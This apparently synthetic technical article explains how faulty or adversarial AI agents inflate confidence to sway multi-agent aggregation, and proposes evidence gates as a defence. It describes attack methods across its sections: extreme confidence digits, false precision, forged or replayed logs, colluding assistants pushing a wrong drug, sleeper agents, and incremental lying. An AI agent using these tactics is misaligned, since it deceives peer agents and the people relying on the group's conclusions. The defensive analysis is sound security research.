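# Inflated Confidence Reports in Multi-Agent AI Systems, and Evidence Gates as a Defence

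## Reported confidence, shared conclusions and evidence gates

A collaborative agent system is a group of AI agents that work on the same question, and a program that combines their reports into one answer or one shared belief about the world. The agents are usually large language models, which generate text and can read logs, call tools and send each other messages. Some are robots, vehicles or sensors controlled by software. The program combines the reports using an aggregation rule, and many aggregation rules give more weight to an agent that reports more certainty. An agent that reports 99% certainty without evidence can therefore move the group towards a conclusion that no agent has evidence for.

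Designers build such groups in several ways. In a debate, language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise over a few rounds. On a voting panel, each model answers and a program counts the votes, sometimes after a debate. Agents with a shared memory record what they find for others to use later, which saves work but also preserves mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how a low-confidence guess can be retrieved from memory as a fact if the system did not store the confidence with it. Robot teams pool observations because no single machine sees enough of the site. Bezerra and Yamazaki (2026) built 350 test scenarios of this kind in *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating*. Each report includes its source, the value it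 claims, a confidence, and the times when the event occurred and the report arrived.

A plain majority vote ignores how sure each agent is, so two agents that guess will outvote one that has worked the answer out. Asking each agent to report its confidence might tell them apart, and it adds only one line to the prompt. Confidence also has uses beyond voting. Lin and colleagues list systems that use it to decide which arguments enter a debate, and others that send each query to the cheapest agent whose confidence clears a threshold.

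### What a reported confidence means

Reported confidence is the number or phrase an agent uses to say how sure it is of its answer. Calibration is how closely reported confidence matches how often the agent is right.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions, reporting 0.9 confidence on 50 of them and 0.6 on the other 50. If it gets 45 of the first batch right and 30 of the second, it is calibrated. If it gets 30 right in each batch, its 0.6 reports are still accurate, but its 0.9 reports are 0.3 too high. The average gap over all 100 answers is then 0.15. This average is the expected calibration error, the usual summary measure of calibration. It is calculated by sorting answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging those differences weighted by bin size.

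Calibrated confidence reports can still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An agent that gets 75 of 100 questions right and reports 0.75 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which 25 answers are wrong. Lin and colleagues make this point about any constant forecast. If a group uses these reports as voting weights, the agent's wrong answers count as much as its right ones. Calibration also can't be judged from a single report of 0.99. It takes a long run of reports, which a group doesn't have for an agent it is working with for the first time.

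Confidence inflation means reporting more confidence than the agent's evidence or record supports. A faulty agent does this unintentionally, because of miscalibration, bad input or a broken tool, while an adversarial agent does it on purpose. The aggregation rule receives the same number in either case. In distributed computing, a participant that may behave arbitrarily is called Byzantine.

### The confidence-weighted vote

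The simplest rule that uses these numbers adds up the confidences behind each answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. If agent $i$ gives answer $a_i$ with confidence $c_i$, the group's answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_i c_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if agent $i$ chose answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

In a constructed example, five agents monitor one server. Four report that it is healthy, each with confidence 0.6. The fifth reports that it has failed, with confidence 0.99, but attaches no log or reading. The confidence reports for "healthy" add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, against 0.99 for "failed", so the group concludes that the server is healthy. The fifth agent holds 29% of the total weight, which is more than an equal share of 20% but not enough to change the result.

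So the plain sum works, at least here. But designers often use other pooling rules, and those that multiply odds instead of adding confidences reverse this result.

Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, built an early system around a confidence-weighted vote. They put three models of that year (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) through up to three rounds of discussion. Each model gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1, and a weighted vote settled the team's answer. They had to ask the models for the confidence, since commercial interfaces gave them no better access to it. They also knew that language models tend to report high confidence across the board, which leaves little to choose between one answer and another. Their remedy was to stretch the scale before the vote:

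| Reported confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 up to, but not including, 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 up to, but not including, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 |

Applying this table to the five server reports reverses the outcome. The four reports of 0.6 get a weight of 0.1 each, 0.4 in total, while the single report of 0.99 gets 0.8, so the group now concludes that the server has failed. If the four agents had each reported 0.61, just 0.01 higher, each report would have weighed 0.3, and "healthy" would have won by 1.2 to 0.8.

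Chen and colleagues also tried four other sets of weights, and accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.77 and 0.79 on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, and between 0.82 and 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. In the server case, those four alternatives, applied to the same bands, give one verdict of "healthy", two of "failed" and one exact tie. Ordinary benchmark accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how a weighting scheme behaves when one agent is wildly overconfident. The benchmarks included no adversarial agent, so they were unlikely to reveal the difference.

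Weighting votes by confidence also brings only a modest gain. On StrategyQA, the weighted vote reached 79.0% and a plain majority vote 77.1%. Adopting the most confident agent's answer reached 74.7%, which was worse than ignoring confidence altogether. These figures come from samples of 100 questions, so the weighted vote's gain over the plain majority is about two questions.

A reported confidence can also affect the result because the other agents read it. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reprints prompts for running ReConcile in which each agent sees the others' answers and confidences, then gives a reconsidered answer. An inflated confidence can therefore sway the other agents' answers before the votes are counted.

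A worked example in *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (2026) follows that route through a mobile network. One agent can see only signalling traffic and the movement of phones between cells, yet it gives a score of 70 for the load on the part of the network that carries users' data. A second agent has counters for that load, which indicate about 35, but it reports 52 after reading the first agent's message. A check on what each agent can see catches the 70 but passes the 52, because only the second agent has data on the load. The first agent's error therefore persists in the second agent's score. This example is also hypothetical rather than measured, but it describes an effect that the voting formula leaves out. The four agents in the server case may not stay at "healthy" once they have read the 0.99.

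*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents' self-reported confidence to weight votes on security decisions. It aims to catch sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger sets off malicious behaviour. A fast screening model reads each instruction sent between agents. Clearly harmless instructions go through, and the rest go to a jury of agents. Each juror gives a risk score and its confidence in that judgement. The system turns the risk score into a vote to pass or block, and weights the vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its reported confidence. For example, a juror with a trust score of 0.5 and a reported confidence of 0.9 has a voting weight of 0.45.

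The trust score improves on taking confidence at face value, because it drops sharply after an audit finds an agent's instruction unsafe and recovers slowly. But every agent starts at 1.0, so before any audits its weight is just its self-reported confidence. The update formula counts only safe and unsafe instructions, not whether a juror's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so an agent that sends safe instructions but exaggerates its confidence as a juror would keep its full weight. Trust also takes time to fall. In a 100-turn demonstration with 20 attacks, the system removed the sleeper agent at turn 69. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes most of the selected jurors are honest.

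### Evidence gates

A program outside the reporting agent enforces an evidence gate, a rule that lets a report change the shared belief only if its evidence passes three checks. The first is evidence coverage, the share of the evidence required for the claim that the agent has supplied. The second is a staleness limit, which excludes evidence that is too old or that predates too much change in the world. The third is a contradiction check, which tests whether the evidence conflicts with the claim or with other admitted evidence and sets what happens if it does. The checks rely on provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from and through whom it passed. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proposes a version in which, by default, a group may move belief away from a hypothesis only when validated evidence contradicts it, so confident messages alone are not enough.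 In the server case, the fifth report arrives with no log, so its coverage is zero and the gate keeps it out of the shared belief, regardless of the reported confidence. The server may still have failed, but the report has no influence until somebody produces a reading.

Most work on such gates dates from 2026 and is still in preprint, and the tests tend to be small. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tests a gate in EvidenceNet, a system for network tasks. The test replays three successful runs to create 27 cases with bad evidence: a reading from the wrong router, a substituted record, or a reading from before a network fault. A baseline that judged only whether the content of the reading satisfied the task admitted all 27. Fixed checks on origin and freshness rejected all 27 and still accepted the 9 clean cases. Because the cases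 come from only three runs, the perfect score mostly confirms that the checks work as designed. The baseline's failure is more informative, since the content of every bad reading appeared to satisfy the task.

### How sure, how often right, and what it can show

An agent's stated confidence, its accuracy, and the evidence it can present for a given claim are different things, and much confusion comes from substituting one for another. The plain confidence-weighted vote uses only stated confidence.

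Bezerra and Yamazaki keep confidence and reliability apart in their benchmark. Each claim there has two possible values, and a report counts with an effective accuracy of

$$0.5 + (\text{confidence} - 0.5) \times \text{reliability}$$

so that a fully reliable source keeps its stated confidence and a source with zero reliability counts as a coin toss. Give the fifth server agent a reliability of 0.2 and its 0.99 becomes 0.598, about what each of the others claimed. The catch is that somebody has to know the 0.2. In the benchmark the specification supplies it; in a working system it has to come from a record, and the record may be short or may concern a different kind of question.

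Agents can also be right without gathering much of the relevant evidence. Yan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CTBench*, gave agents 234 network-troubleshooting tasks for which telecom experts had listed the necessary diagnostic commands. They measured evidence coverage as the share of those commands that each agent ran. On 108 tasks that involved tracing a path through a network, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 got 88% right while running 56% of the listed commands. On 126 fault-finding tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 was right more often than HermesAgent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (35% against 17%) but ran a smaller share of the listed commands (27% against 41%). The measure credits only the exact commands on the experts' route, so it understates the evidence gathered by an agent that found another sound route. Even so, a gate based on coverage would have blocked many correct answers from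 Claude Code, the more accurate of the two agents on fault-finding.

Real designs mix the three questions, sometimes awkwardly. *SEPM* (2026), a memory system for collaborating agents, first discards any evidence with a confidence below 0.70. It then ranks the rest by source, with official or environment state at the top and an agent's own inference at the bottom. The first step would handle the server case badly, discarding all four reports of 0.6 and keeping the unsupported 0.99. The ranking would correct this, because under SEPM's rules an agent's inference alone cannot establish an external state, so the controller would have to check the server.

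## Threat models: who misreports and what they control

The fifth server agent, which reports a failure at 0.99 confidence and attaches no log, might have a broken sensor, or someone might have taken it over to force a restart. A gate that requires a log blocks the report in either case, but lets it through if the agent can also write a false log. A claim that a gate works is therefore incomplete without a description of the opponent, which is called the threat model.

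### What a threat model has to state

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, what it can do, how many agents it may control, and which parts of the system it cannot affect.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular one. The two goals are the same when the only possible diagnoses are "healthy" and "failed", because there is only one wrong answer, but they differ when there are twenty.

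An attacker's knowledge can include the honest agents' responses, the aggregation rule, and the language model that runs the rule, if there is one. Wang and colleagues include an attacker that sees every honest response. They doubt that such attackers are common, but this case gives an upper bound on the damage. Knowing the rule matters a good deal when the rule weights answers by confidence. For example, an attacker who knew the ReConcile weights would know that a report of 1.0 counts 25% more than a report of 0.99.

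Attackers' powers vary more from paper to paper. In *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), a malicious agent can send any message, ignore a task or stall, but it can't forge other agents' messages or read messages between them. It may be malicious when it joins or become malicious later through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model reads). *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent groups, also lets the attacker add malicious tools to an agent's toolkit, so an agent that isn't malicious can pass on false readings.

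The number of bad agents needs a limit, because no rule works if every agent lies. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a local limit, under which no agent outside the bad set may have more than $F$ neighbours inside it. Both faulty and adversarial agents count towards $F$. In one set-up with seven agents and $F = 3$, the bad set consisted of two weak models and one adversary, so honest but incompetent agents took up two of the three places. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects to any such limit because classical guarantees assume the number of bad agents is fixed and known, while in a running system one compromised agent can infect others.

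Finally, a threat model specifies which parts of the system are trusted. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), these are the code that intercepts an agent's actions, the code that tracks provenance, and the monitor that applies the policy. The paper also assumes that the policy matches what the user wants, so its guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

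### Six levels of control

The table applies these questions to inflated confidence, with the server case as the example.

| Who misreports | In the server case | What a gate would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty agent that is merely miscalibrated | It mistakes a slow reply for a failure and reports 0.99 | Ask for the log whatever the confidence, and correct the agent's later figures from its record |
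| An agent that controls its own confidence figure | It reports 0.99 because the figure carries weight | Ignore the figure when deciding on admission, and again when setting the weight afterwards |
| An agent that also selects or forges evidence | It attaches an invented log, or the one failed request in a thousand | Fetch the reading directly or verify its origin, and fix in advance which readings the claim needs |
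| Several agents that collude, or one that poses as several | Three agents report the failure, all on the word of one | Verify identities, and count separate origins of evidence instead of reports |
| An attacker that can delay or replay messages | A genuine failure log from last week arrives as today's | Check the time of the reading against something the sender can't alter, and treat silence as missing evidence |
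| An attacker that compromises the checker | The gate admits the report because the attacker rewrote its rules | Nothing it can do alone: the protection has to come from outside, through restricted access and a second, separate check |

A coverage rule deals with most of the first two rows. From the third row on, the gate needs facts that the report cannot supply, such as who produced a reading and when. This requirement is much harder to meet, and a gate that meets it in one row may still fail in the next. Real evidence is even harder to deal with when an agent has copied it or chosen it selectively.

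Some published defences fail under the threat model in the second row. DynaTrust, from Li and colleagues, is one, because its voting weights still depend on self-reported confidence. Lee and colleagues similarly criticise CP-WBFT, an earlier method that selects answers by self-reported confidence, for assuming that even a Byzantine agent reports its confidence honestly. In their own method, each receiving agent scores the answers it gets, so the sender no longer controls the score. But the sender still writes the answer, and a plausible false answer may score well.

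*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (2026) goes no further than the third row. Its adversaries fully control the documents they contribute, but they make up less than half of the participants and act independently, so its results can't be carried over to a group that colludes.

### Confidence inflation in a catalogue of threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists "Confidence Score Inflation" as one of 193 threats in nine categories. In this threat, downstream agents trust a report marked 95% over one marked 70%, and the inflated score then passes along a chain of approvals. The paper was written in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards institute.

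In other entries, the inflation comes from outside the reporting agent. In one, a compromised grading program might count the policy violations that an agent mentions rather than the ones it commits. Any defence that replaces stated confidence with a track record is vulnerable to this, because the record depends on accurate grading.

Another threat concerns what a human supervisor sees. A screen shows 85% confidence for a refund, while a compromised fraud-detection agent has reported 95% and a policy agent 60%. If the screen shows a plain weighted average, the compromised agent has about 71% of the weight, but the supervisor can't tell this from the 85% alone.

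The catalogue is more useful as a checklist of threats than as evidence of how often they occur. Generative AI drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, and an expert reviewed them for plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues also scored 16 security frameworks against the final list. The best one, from the non-profit OWASP, scored 65.3% coverage, but they also write that no framework covers a majority of any category. Both claims can't be true if "coverage" means the share of threats covered, so the percentage calls for some caution.

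### Colluding assistants around an AI doctor

Colluding agents can create false certainty without reporting a confidence score. *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, a preprint by Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025), puts an AI doctor among assistant agents that all recommend the same wrong treatment. In its example, the correct prescription for high blood pressure is lisinopril, but four assistants recommend hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and cite "updated protocols" that they never show. The doctor acknowledges the guideline, takes the repeated agreement as a sign that practice has changed, and prescribes hydroxyzine.

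The main test used 50 questions about common medicines and four colluding assistants, and mostly ran on the model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An attack succeeded if the prescription differed from the reference answer in any way, including dose or frequency.

| Doctor | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Scripted to accept the consensus of more than three assistants | 100% |
| Instructed to respect majority opinion | 98% |
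| Given no instruction about the majority | 98% |
| With a verifier that checks the prescription | 0% |

These numbers are less informative than they look. The scripted doctor accepts any consensus of more than three assistants, and it faced four colluding ones, so its 100% follows from the script. The doctor with no instruction often named the right drug but got the dose wrong. Bashir and colleagues give no result for that doctor without colluding assistants, so it is unclear how many of its errors the collusion caused. The 98% for the doctor told to respect the majority is probably the most useful figure, but it also lacks a comparison run.

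They also conclude that coordinated wrong advice does more harm than scattered wrong advice. That may well be right, but every assistant in the described set-up pushed the same wrong answer, so the test doesn't compare the two. In a smaller trial on single questions, with Llama and Grok 4 Fast, two assistants failed to mislead the scripted doctor or the majority-respecting one, but groups of four and six misled both. Two assistants were enough to mislead the uninstructed doctor.

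The verifier relied on the reference answers. A checker that has the answers will score 100%, and Bashir and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. A working hospital system would have to find the right guideline, apply it to the patient and keep attackers from editing it. The case for a gate here rests on the simpler fact that all four assistants supplied reports and none supplied a document. A rule requiring the updated protocol would have rejected all four reports, and applying it would not have required knowing the right drug.

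### Vehicles that share what they see

Vehicles have less time to check a report. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied vehicles that describe their surroundings and intentions to each other in ordinary language. They ran 32 critical traffic scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, with four vehicles in each, and ranked attackers by their level of access. Attackers with the least access can only block messages. Those at the next level can delay or resend messages, those above them can rewrite messages, and those with the most access can invent extra vehicles that back up a false report.

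Replay comes earlier in that order than in the table of six levels because the attacker starts with different access. Someone interfering with a radio link can often delay a message without being able to change it. A compromised agent already controls its own messages but needs further access to interfere with those of other agents.

The driving score below is a percentage, and higher is better. The detection score, F1, combines the share of flagged senders that were bad with the share of bad senders that the defence flagged.

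| Condition | Driving score, no defence | Driving score, with defence | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reports, no attack | 55.94 | | |
| No sharing, no attack | 34.72 | | |
| Blocked messages | 39.60 | | 51.05 |
| Delayed or replayed messages | 42.30 | 46.26 | 33.43 |
| False content | 30.31 | 51.27 | 62.25 |
| False content and invented vehicles | 35.13 | 52.62 | 67.32 |

False content lowered the vehicles' score below what they got without sharing. Adding invented vehicles didn't lower the score further, which surprised Gao and colleagues. At least in this simulator, a more powerful attacker doesn't always do more damage.

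Replay was the hardest attack to detect. A replayed message was true once, so its content offers little evidence of the attack, and a check based only on message content scored 14.72. Comparing messages with the vehicle's own view, other vehicles' reports and earlier messages raised the score to 33.43, which is still poor. An evidence gate would need a reliable timestamp on each observation. Gao and colleagues mostly look for inconsistencies, and leave protocol design and stronger message encryption to future work.

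Their defence also differs from a gate in that it averages the results of its checks. Three checks each give a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the system flags a sender if the average exceeds 2.5. If one check gives a 5 and the others give a 1, the average is 2.33 and the message passes. A gate that requires every check to pass would reject the message, but it would also raise more false alarms.

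The defence was also too slow with GPT-4.1, taking about a second per decision when real-time use requires 20 to 500 milliseconds. The simulator waited for every model to answer before moving on, but real traffic would keep moving.

### Why fault and attack need different answers

In Lee and colleagues' threat model, an adversarial agent can send different messages to different neighbours, but those neighbours still can't distinguish it from a faulty agent.

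The difference matters when correcting the error. If the answers an agent reports at 0.9 confidence have been right 60% of the time, a program can treat its next 0.9 as 0.6. That correction should hold as long as the questions stay similar, because a miscalibrated agent isn't trying to defeat it.

An adversarial agent can answer 50 routine questions at 0.9 confidence, get 45 right, and then lie at the same confidence on an important one. Its record was perfectly calibrated before the lie, so the correction leaves the lie at 0.9. Even after the lie is discovered, the agent's record is still 45 out of 51, or 88%. The agent might also return under a new name. DynaTrust starts every agent with full trust, so a new identity, if the system allowed one, would be trusted more than an identity with a damaged record.

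Researchers who test a defence therefore need to state whether the attacker could adapt to it. Wang and colleagues define an attacker that can adapt to any aggregation rule, including future ones, and they test their own defence against a version tailored to it. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) leaves adaptive attackers to future work and tests against one that knows nothing about the model judging its inputs. That is a reasonable starting point, but a high detection rate under those conditions could fall once attackers learn how the judge works. Researchers also need to state whether insider agents that lie about their confidence can adapt to the defence being tested.

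Treating every fault as an attack can also exclude agents that would recover. Lee and colleagues call faulty agents "temporary" Byzantine agents because a few rounds of revision may correct their answers. A gate that expelled the fifth server agent after one unsupported report would lose the good readings it could provide after somebody fixed its sensor. Rejecting the report and keeping the agent avoids this, but it also gives an adversary another try. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval systems whose confidence scores vary from run to run, so the same request eventually clears the threshold if it is submitted often enough. A gate that allows second attempts therefore has to give the same verdict on the same evidence every time, which fixed checks can do but a language model acting as the judge may not.

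## How one overconfident report moves a group: the mathematics

The plain confidence-weighted vote kept the server group's answer at "healthy" because it gives a report of 0.99 only 1.65 times the weight of a report of 0.6. Even a report of 1.0 would get only 1.67 times the weight, so an agent gains little by exaggerating. Several other pooling rules have no such ceiling, but designers use them because they often work better when every agent is honest.

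### Adding log-odds

The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1 and 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Suppose that, before anyone reports, the server is as likely to have failed as not. A calibrated agent's report of 0.6 for "healthy" is then 1.5 times as likely if the server is healthy as if it has failed, and Bayes' rule multiplies the group's odds by 1.5. If the agents make their errors independently, each further report multiplies the odds again. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

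$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_{i\ \text{says failed}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; - \sum_{i\ \text{says healthy}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $P$ is the group's probability that the server has failed. The four reports of 0.6 contribute 4 × 0.405 = 1.62 for "healthy", and the single report of 0.99 contributes 4.60 for "failed". The difference is 2.97, or odds of about 19.6 to 1, so the group puts 95% on failure.

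That conclusion would be correct if all five agents were honest and calibrated. Four independent agents that are each wrong 40% of the time will all be wrong together in 2.6% of cases, while a calibrated agent that reports 0.99 is wrong in only 1%. This comparison doesn't hold when the agent has no basis for reporting 0.99.

| Fifth agent's report | Worth in reports of 0.6, linear vote | Worth in reports of 0.6, log-odds | Group's probability of failure, log-odds |
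|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 3.4 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 1.65 | 11.3 | 95% |
| 0.999 | 1.67 | 17.0 | 99.5% |
| 0.9999 | 1.67 | 22.7 | 99.95% |

When log-odds are summed, a report's influence grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Each extra nine adds about 2.3 to the sum, about the same as 5.7 more agents reporting 0.6, and the sender only has to type one more digit. A report of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so no number of ordinary reports can outweigh it.

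Averaging the log-odds instead of adding them makes the group less certain but doesn't change which outcome it favours. In the server case, the average gives a 64% probability of failure. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) compares this method, called logarithmic pooling, with a plain average of probabilities. When one expert gives an outcome a 99.9% probability and another gives it 50%, logarithmic pooling returns about 97% and the plain average about 75%.

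The plain average would put the probability that the server has failed at 52%, because it counts the 40% that each honest agent assigned to failure, which the weighted vote ignored. But the fifth agent's report makes up only a fifth of the average, so raising it from 0.99 to 1.0 moves the result by 0.2 percentage points.

Neyman and Roughgarden show that with logarithmic pooling, no method of learning the experts' weights from experience can guarantee good weights against an unrestricted liar. They score forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Suppose there are 20 rounds and the liar starts with at least half the weight. In the first round it gives the true outcome a probability of $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. The group's loss is then about 10 or more, while a second expert that said 50/50 loses 0.69. If the second expert is perfect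 from then on, it loses nothing more, so the group can never catch up. With more rounds, the liar can make the gap larger by reporting a more extreme probability.

Assuming that the experts are calibrated avoids the problem. The algorithm's expected extra loss over $T$ rounds, compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight, then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}\log T$, so the extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof also holds if the experts are only approximately calibrated, provided none of them understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor. The expert in the counterexample violates this condition.

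### What a cap does

A cap replaces any report above a set limit with the limit itself. The other four agents' combined odds for "healthy" are 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06. A cap of 0.9 lowers the fifth agent's odds for failure from 99 to 9, and the group still puts 64% on failure. A cap of 0.8 lowers them to 4, which reduces the group's probability of failure to 44%, so the group favours "healthy". The two outcomes are equally likely at a cap of about 0.835.

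That threshold is specific to this group. If only two honest agents had reported 0.6, the cap would have to be below about 0.69. Two liars at a cap of 0.8 would outweigh the four honest agents and put the group's estimate at 76% for failure. A designer who sets the cap in advance is therefore guessing how many honest agents will report and how confident they will be.

Caps also reduce the influence of honest agents with strong evidence. If the fifth agent had a log proving the failure, a cap would still lower its reported confidence to 0.8, and four agents that were little better than guessing would outvote it. This is the main argument for judging the evidence as well as the reported confidence.

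A cap does satisfy the condition for Neyman and Roughgarden's guarantee. An agent limited to 0.8 must leave at least 0.2 for the other outcome, so it can't understate that outcome by more than a factor of five. But the guarantee concerns losses over a long series of forecasts, and a lying agent may need to win only one vote.

### Measurements weighted by claimed precision

Robots and sensors often report a quantity and a standard deviation, which describes the typical size of the error. The usual way to combine independent readings weights each one by the inverse of its variance, the square of the standard deviation:

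$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If four agents each measure a distance as 10 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres, each reading has a weight of 1/4, and together they have a weight of 1. If a fifth agent claims 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, its reading has a weight of 4, and the fused estimate is (1 × 10 + 4 × 20) / 5 = 18 metres. The fifth agent has 80% of the weight. The group claims a standard deviation of 0.45 metres, although its estimate is 8 metres from what four of its five members measured.

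An agent can gain influence by lying even more easily here than with log-odds. Halving its claimed standard deviation quadruples its weight, whereas an agent reporting 0.99 has to report about 0.9999 just to double its log-odds. Holding the fused estimate at 11 metres would take 144 honest readings instead of four.

The false precision also affects the group's estimate long after the report. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (Zamani, Trumpf and Manzie, 2023) describes how an estimate that becomes too certain too early is hard to correct with later information. In the example, after the group settles on 18 metres, it needs 20 more honest readings of 10 metres to bring the estimate back to 14.

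A floor on the standard deviation an agent may claim is equivalent to a cap. A floor of 1 metre brings the estimate down to 15 metres, and a floor of 2 metres gives every reading equal weight and brings it down to 12. But a floor does not limit the distance an agent can claim. With equal weights, an agent that reported 100 metres instead of 20 would pull the estimate up to 28. The median of the five readings is 10 metres whether that agent reports 20 or 100.

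### Covariance intersection guards against a different error

Both log-odds addition and inverse-variance weighting assume independent errors. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1. If their errors are independent, the fused estimate has a variance of 0.5. If the estimates are copies with the same error, the second adds no information, so a fused variance of 0.5 is unjustified.

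Covariance intersection is a standard remedy for groups that don't know how far their estimates overlap. For two estimates A and B of a single quantity, it uses

$$\frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}^2} = \frac{\omega}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_B^2}, \qquad \hat{x} = \hat{\sigma}^2\left(\frac{\omega\, x_A}{\sigma_A^2} + \frac{(1-\omega)\, x_B}{\sigma_B^2}\right)$$

with $\omega$ between 0 and 1. Because the two weights add up to 1, two copies with a variance of 1 fuse to a variance of 1, whatever the choice of $\omega$. *State Estimation* notes the price: the 2026 text calls the results pessimistic, since the method treats all sources as fully correlated and gets no benefit from any that are independent.

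The usual choice of $\omega$ minimises the fused uncertainty, measured in several dimensions by the trace or log-determinant of the covariance matrix, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. In one dimension, the formula makes $1/\hat{\sigma}^2$ a weighted average of $1/\sigma_A^2$ and $1/\sigma_B^2$, which is largest when all the weight goes to the larger term. The method therefore adopts the estimate with the smaller claimed variance and discards the other.

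In the distance example, the four honest readings combine to 10 metres with a standard deviation of 2. Combining that result with the fifth report gives 20 metres, exactly the liar's figure, whereas ordinary inverse-variance weighting left the honest readings 20% of the weight. The same thing happens in several dimensions whenever one claimed region of uncertainty lies inside the other, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out.

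This is consistent with the method's guarantee. Zamani and colleagues state that covariance intersection won't produce an overconfident result if neither input's reported error is smaller than its actual error. An agent that overstates its precision breaks that condition.

The paper's algorithm would catch this lie, because a receiver discards a neighbour's estimate if its region of uncertainty doesn't overlap with the receiver's own. If regions extend one standard deviation to each side, the honest agents' regions run from 8 to 12 metres and the liar's from 19.5 to 20.5, so the honest agents would discard the report. But a claim of 12 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 would pass, and a patient liar could probably move the group a little at a time.

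### When agents keep talking

The rules so far combine each report once. A debate runs for several rounds, which gives a false report repeated chances to take effect.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model this process with the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, which social scientists developed to describe how people's opinions change in groups. If $b_i(t)$ is agent $i$'s belief in round $t$, then

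$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\Big[\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's starting belief, and $\gamma_i$, its stubbornness, measures how strongly that starting belief influences it. $\alpha_i$ measures how much of its current view the agent keeps, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of its attention it gives to agent $j$.

Suppose the four honest server agents have no stubbornness ($\gamma = 0$), keep half of their current view each round ($\alpha = 0.5$), and weight the other four agents equally. They start with a 40% probability of failure, and the fifth agent reports 99% every round. Each round closes one eighth of the remaining gap between their belief and 99%. Their belief passes 50% in the second round and reaches about 83% in the tenth. It would approach 99% if the debate continued indefinitely.

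That last result is general. By never changing its stated confidence, a single agent eventually pulls every agreeable agent connected to it to that level, even if they give its reports little weight.

Giving the honest agents some stubbornness prevents a complete takeover. Abedini and colleagues combine the two traits into one number, the effective pull of peers:

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha+\gamma\alpha}$$

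With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, $\psi$ is 2/3. The group's final average is then a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs. The attacker dominates if its share of the weight exceeds one half, which depends on the network. In a star network, all messages pass through one central agent, called the hub, and the other agents are called leaves.

| Attacker's position | The attacker dominates $N$ agents if | With five agents and $\psi = 2/3$ |
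|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | $\psi > \frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}$ | It dominates, since 0.667 exceeds 0.375 |
| Fully connected network | $w_a > \frac{(N-2)(1-\psi)}{N\psi}$ | It needs over 30% of each agent's attention |
| Leaf of a star | $w_a > \frac{(N-2)(1-\psi^2)}{2\psi+\psi^2(N-2)}$ | It needs over 62.5% of the hub's attention |

The symbol $w_a$ is the share of attention the attacker gets. Adding honest agents raises all three thresholds. As a fully connected network grows, the attacker's share approaches zero if all agents pay equal attention to each other, but a hub attacker keeps a share of $\psi$ at any network size.

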